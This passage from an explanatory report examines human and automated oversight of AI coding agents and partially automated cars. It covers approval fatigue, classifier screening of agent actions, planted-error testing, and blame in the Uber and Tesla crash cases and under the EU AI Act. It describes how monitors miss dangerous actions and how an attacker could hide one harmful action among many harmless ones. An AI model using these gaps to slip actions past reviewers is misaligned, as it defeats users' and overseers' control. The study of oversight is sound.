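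A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 (9%) that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

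Two-thirds of the solutions in this experiment were defective, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be of an agent that usually succeeds. However, some said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of professional programmers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses.

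### Fewer approvals and planned checkpoints

One response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through. Referring only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%. An attacker could also exploit the fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones.

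The result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. Anthropic's testers were poor reviewers from the start, so even if shorter sessions had kept them all at 17%, they would still have approved five out of six dangerous commands. Fewer requests will help much more if the user can also see from each one what the action would do and whether anyone could undo it.

Another option is to plan checkpoints within a task. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's progress at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). Both results are about preferences and don't show that people catch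 more errors at checkpoints.

Checkpoints suit reversible work because a programmer can review changes in a batch. A checkpoint has to come before any irreversible step, so the agent must recognise that step or, better, lack the access to take it without permission. Approving a plan is not enough by itself because the agent may depart from it, though Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

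### Automated screening

Several companies have replaced most human approvals with an automated reviewer. In Claude Code's version, file reads and code edits within the project are not screened, since programmers can review and undo the edits. The reviewer checks most of the riskier actions, such as shell commands, in two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reasons about those. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

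The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a human has to decide.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a separate agent to approve or refuse actions that reach outside a restricted area of the computer. The coding tool Cursor also screens actions this way. Gomes and McPeak report, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

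Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Because the user knows better than any classifier what they meant, a good referral would have them confirm whether they intended this particular consequence and leave the technical screening to the classifier.

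### Measuring whether review works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That means comparing outcomes with and without the reviewer, and counting approvals is useless for this. By this measure, Anthropic's testers would have added six catches to the classifier's 937.

Serious harm is too rare for most organisations to measure directly, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for signs of failing attention. A reviewer may spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or take no longer over complex actions than simple ones. These signs are easy to record but ambiguous, since a reviewer may speed up because they have learned what to look for. Employees who know their employer is timing them can also leave a request open while doing something else. Self-reports are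 no more reliable, given how confident people were about defective code. Dissanayake and colleagues found that eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably identify good review either.

Planted errors, like the fake weapons in airport X-rays, test reviewers more directly. An employer inserts a known mistake, checks whether the reviewer catches it, and responds to a miss with a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows how to plant errors safely, by changing only the text of the request. But a few planted errors give only a rough score. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would catch between three and seven out of ten about 89% of the time, so ten tests can hardly distinguish a fair reviewer from a good one.

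### Does screening replace oversight or make it possible?

Screening arguably replaces oversight because the person then sees so little of what the agent does. If the classifier misses a dangerous action, nobody is alerted. Someone who rarely reviews commands may also lose the ability to judge them, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The company that writes the classifier's default rules decides much of what counts as dangerous. A programmer who used to read every request carefully may end up less safe with the classifier, and Anthropic itself calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

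The opposing argument is that screening removes a task people were already failing at and frees them for reviews where their judgement matters, such as those of plans, referrals and finished work. Someone who gets one request a day may take it more seriously than someone who gets a hundred. People can also oversee the screening system by examining what it blocked and missed, and tightening its rules.

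Limited data from real use favour automated screening over manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated screening. But users chose which mode to use, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so different kinds of work could explain part of the gap.

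Whether screening makes oversight possible depends on what people do with the attention it frees, which none of these studies measured. One figure from Anthropic suggests that people may use it to produce more. Among business customers who adopted automated screening, users submitted about 25% more code changes. If the total time for reviewing finished code stays the same, each change gets about 20% less review time.

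## Who is responsible when an overseer fails to act

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment never ran, so nobody had to answer for approving them. Suppose a programmer approved such a command on a real project and it wiped a customer's data. The customer could blame the programmer, who could have refused, or the agent's maker, which relied on a safeguard that failed 86% of the time in its own test. The court cases most relevant to this choice involve cars.

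### A duty that people cannot reliably perform

Blaming the overseer may be unfair. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a philosophical account of "meaningful human control", in which people are responsible for what a machine does only if they understand how it decides and can intervene effectively. An overseer who gets a warning 0.2 seconds before a crash cannot intervene effectively.

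Blaming the overseer may also fail to protect anyone. Punishment after a crash prevents harm only if the prospect of it changes what people do beforehand, and a driver who is watching the road and wrongly believes that the car will brake sees no reason to act differently. The duty can even increase the risk of harm if a company treats the human as a safeguard and leaves out an automatic one. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

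Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

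Elish traces part of the problem to certification rules. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, only the pilot counts as having failed.

People sometimes blame the manufacturer or the machine rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' reports of pain. Operators are easier to blame when there was something they could visibly have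 done.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame in America, not legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

### What the overseer chose to do

The usual reply is that many overseers fail because they choose to do something else, such as use a phone, rather than because they reach the limits of human attention. A driver can leave a phone in a bag, even though nobody can choose to be immune to the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. Excusing the driver would remove one reason to put the phone away.

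Some duties are easier to justify than others. A driver overseeing an automated car can put the phone away, stay sober and stay in the seat, but can't notice every failure that occurs without warning. The choice to pick up a phone also depends partly on the machine, since months of trouble-free driving make doing so look safe.

Prosecution is probably a weak deterrent if it happens only after a crash. Crashes are rare, and a driver who reads at 70 mph is already risking death, so a small added chance of prosecution may not change their behavior. Drivers can be fined for holding a phone even if they have not crashed, and a car can respond to inattention within seconds with an alert or lockout. The Tesla drivers whom Mueller and colleagues studied adjusted to their car's alerts within a month.

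### Two criminal cases

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber over its fatal crash in Tempe, but later charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which Scripps News says carried at least a year in prison. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

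The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. If she was reading work messages, her employer had helped create the distraction. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the two accounts.

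The other case began in Gardena, California, in December 2019. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a motorway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to two charges of grossly negligent vehicular manslaughter. The case was believed to be the first US felony prosecution of a driver using partial automation.

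The driver faced more than seven years in prison but received two years of probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* adds that the sentence included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. A judge later ordered him to pay just over $23,000 in restitution, the same day Tesla recalled Autopilot. A lawyer for one victim's family said in Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) that limiting Autopilot to motorways would probably have prevented the deaths. Both victims' families had also sued Tesla and the driver.

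### The Benavides verdict

In a civil case, a jury can divide fault among several parties. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

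Claims Journal (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a death involving Autopilot. The driver was held responsible for the other 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $243 million. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

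The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a restriction on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. They also attacked Tesla's marketing. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge mentioned in a pre-trial opinion a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." Tesla's lawyers replied that the driver had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

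The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that the driver caused the crash by recklessly misusing the car. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver assistance. The brief adds that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, and Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. By 2023, Ford and General Motors were using cameras to monitor drivers and mostly confining their systems to motorways, but that does not establish what a carmaker should have done in 2019.

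The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026). That limit would cut Tesla's total to about $172 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

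### What the outcomes say about blame

The two criminal cases partly fit Elish's account. In each, only the person in the driving seat was convicted, although federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Tesla's checks on drivers. But the sentences were much lighter than the original charges allowed. A civil court can also hold a company liable when prosecutors do not charge it. In Florida, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but still made Tesla pay far more than its share of the losses.

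The evidence for deterrence is thin. Experts quoted by The Star saw the Gardena charges as a warning to drivers, but none of these cases shows whether other drivers took notice. The outcomes also came slowly. Vasquez pleaded guilty about five years after the crash, and the Benavides verdict took more than six.

None of the three drivers was shown to have watched the road but wrongly trusted the car, as some drivers did at the Volvo test track. A conviction in such a case would be much harder to defend, because the driver would have followed the manual's instructions.

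### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act tries to make oversight work before anything goes wrong by giving duties to *providers*, who develop AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including when misuse is reasonably foreseeable. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

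Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. They believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but doubt that it puts the duty on the right party. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, yet over-reliance also depends on the overseer's motivation and how the deployer organises the work. It is also hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision, because someone would have to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

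Awareness of risks may not help much. The Volvo drivers had been told their car might miss an obstacle, and Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets a level of attention. A hospital could give one trained doctor 20 AI results to check in a day, or 500, without breaching a numerical limit in either. A regulator might object that 500 is too many, since Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, but would have to argue the point. UN Regulation 171, by contrast, requires a Level 2 car to react within five seconds when its driver looks away. The most specific rule in Article 14 is that at least two people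 must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and late national enforcement arrangements as reasons. It also softens a separate duty on staff training, so that companies must take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough but no longer have to ensure that they do.

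Even then, the two articles will not cover many of the overseers discussed here. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law. A coding agent does not count as high-risk just because it can delete files, and a person using one for a private project is not a deployer. Neither article determines who must compensate the victim when oversight fails.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

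The law could hold the overseer fully responsible, hold the maker fully responsible while the system is active, or divide responsibility between them according to what each could have prevented. A calculation with invented numbers shows how each rule affects the maker's reasons to design a system that keeps the overseer attentive. Suppose a better driver-monitoring camera adds $50 to the cost of making a car and would prevent one $10 million crash for every 100,000 cars. The camera would then prevent $100 of harm per car, so it is worth fitting.

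| Who pays for the crashes | What the maker saves per car by fitting the camera | Does fitting it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer pays for all | $0 | No |
| Maker pays for all while the system is active | $100 | Yes |
| Maker always pays a third | $33 | No |
| Maker pays in full if a reasonable precaution would have prevented the crash | $100 | Yes |

If the driver overseeing an automated car must pay for all the damage in a crash, the carmaker gains nothing from installing a camera to monitor the driver's attention unless customers or regulators demand one or it improves the car's safety rating. The driver has good reason to be careful but cannot redesign the car.

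Holding the maker solely responsible gives it the strongest reason to prevent crashes by any means, including strict lockouts. This approach suits Level 3, where the driver is permitted to stop watching, and both the UK's immunity for users and China's draft law partly adopt it for traffic offences. It suits Level 2 less well, because safety there still depends on the driver, who would have less reason to keep watching. A maker might also respond by withdrawing the system.

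The table shows a problem with dividing responsibility by fixed percentages. When either party could have prevented a crash on its own, each has reason to take full care only if it faces the full loss, and shares that add up to 100% cannot make both face it. The law can avoid this problem by requiring the maker to pay in full when it left out a reasonable precaution, and by separately fining or prosecuting drivers for things within their control, such as phone use and drinking.

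Punitive damages are a cruder solution. In the Benavides case, Tesla's share of the compensation covers only a third of the losses, but punitive damages bring its total bill to nearly twice the losses. That would be about the right incentive if roughly half of such crashes led to a payout, and too strong if nearly all did. The Chamber of Commerce argues that awards on this scale will lead carmakers to abandon technology that saves lives. Abandoning automatic emergency braking would be a serious loss, because it prevents crashes. The argument is weaker when applied to partial automation, because IIHS has found no reduction in crash rates beyond what crash-avoidance features already achieve.

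Dividing responsibility by what each party could have prevented also requires good records. A court needs to know where the driver was looking, what the car detected and what information it gave the driver. Some of that was missing after the San Antonio crash. For an AI agent, a court would need a log of each request as the user saw it. If the request named only a setup script and didn't show what the script would delete, the maker could have prevented the harm more easily than the user. If the user had switched off permission checks to save time, much of the responsibility would fall on the user, or on an employer who set a workload that left no time to read the requests.
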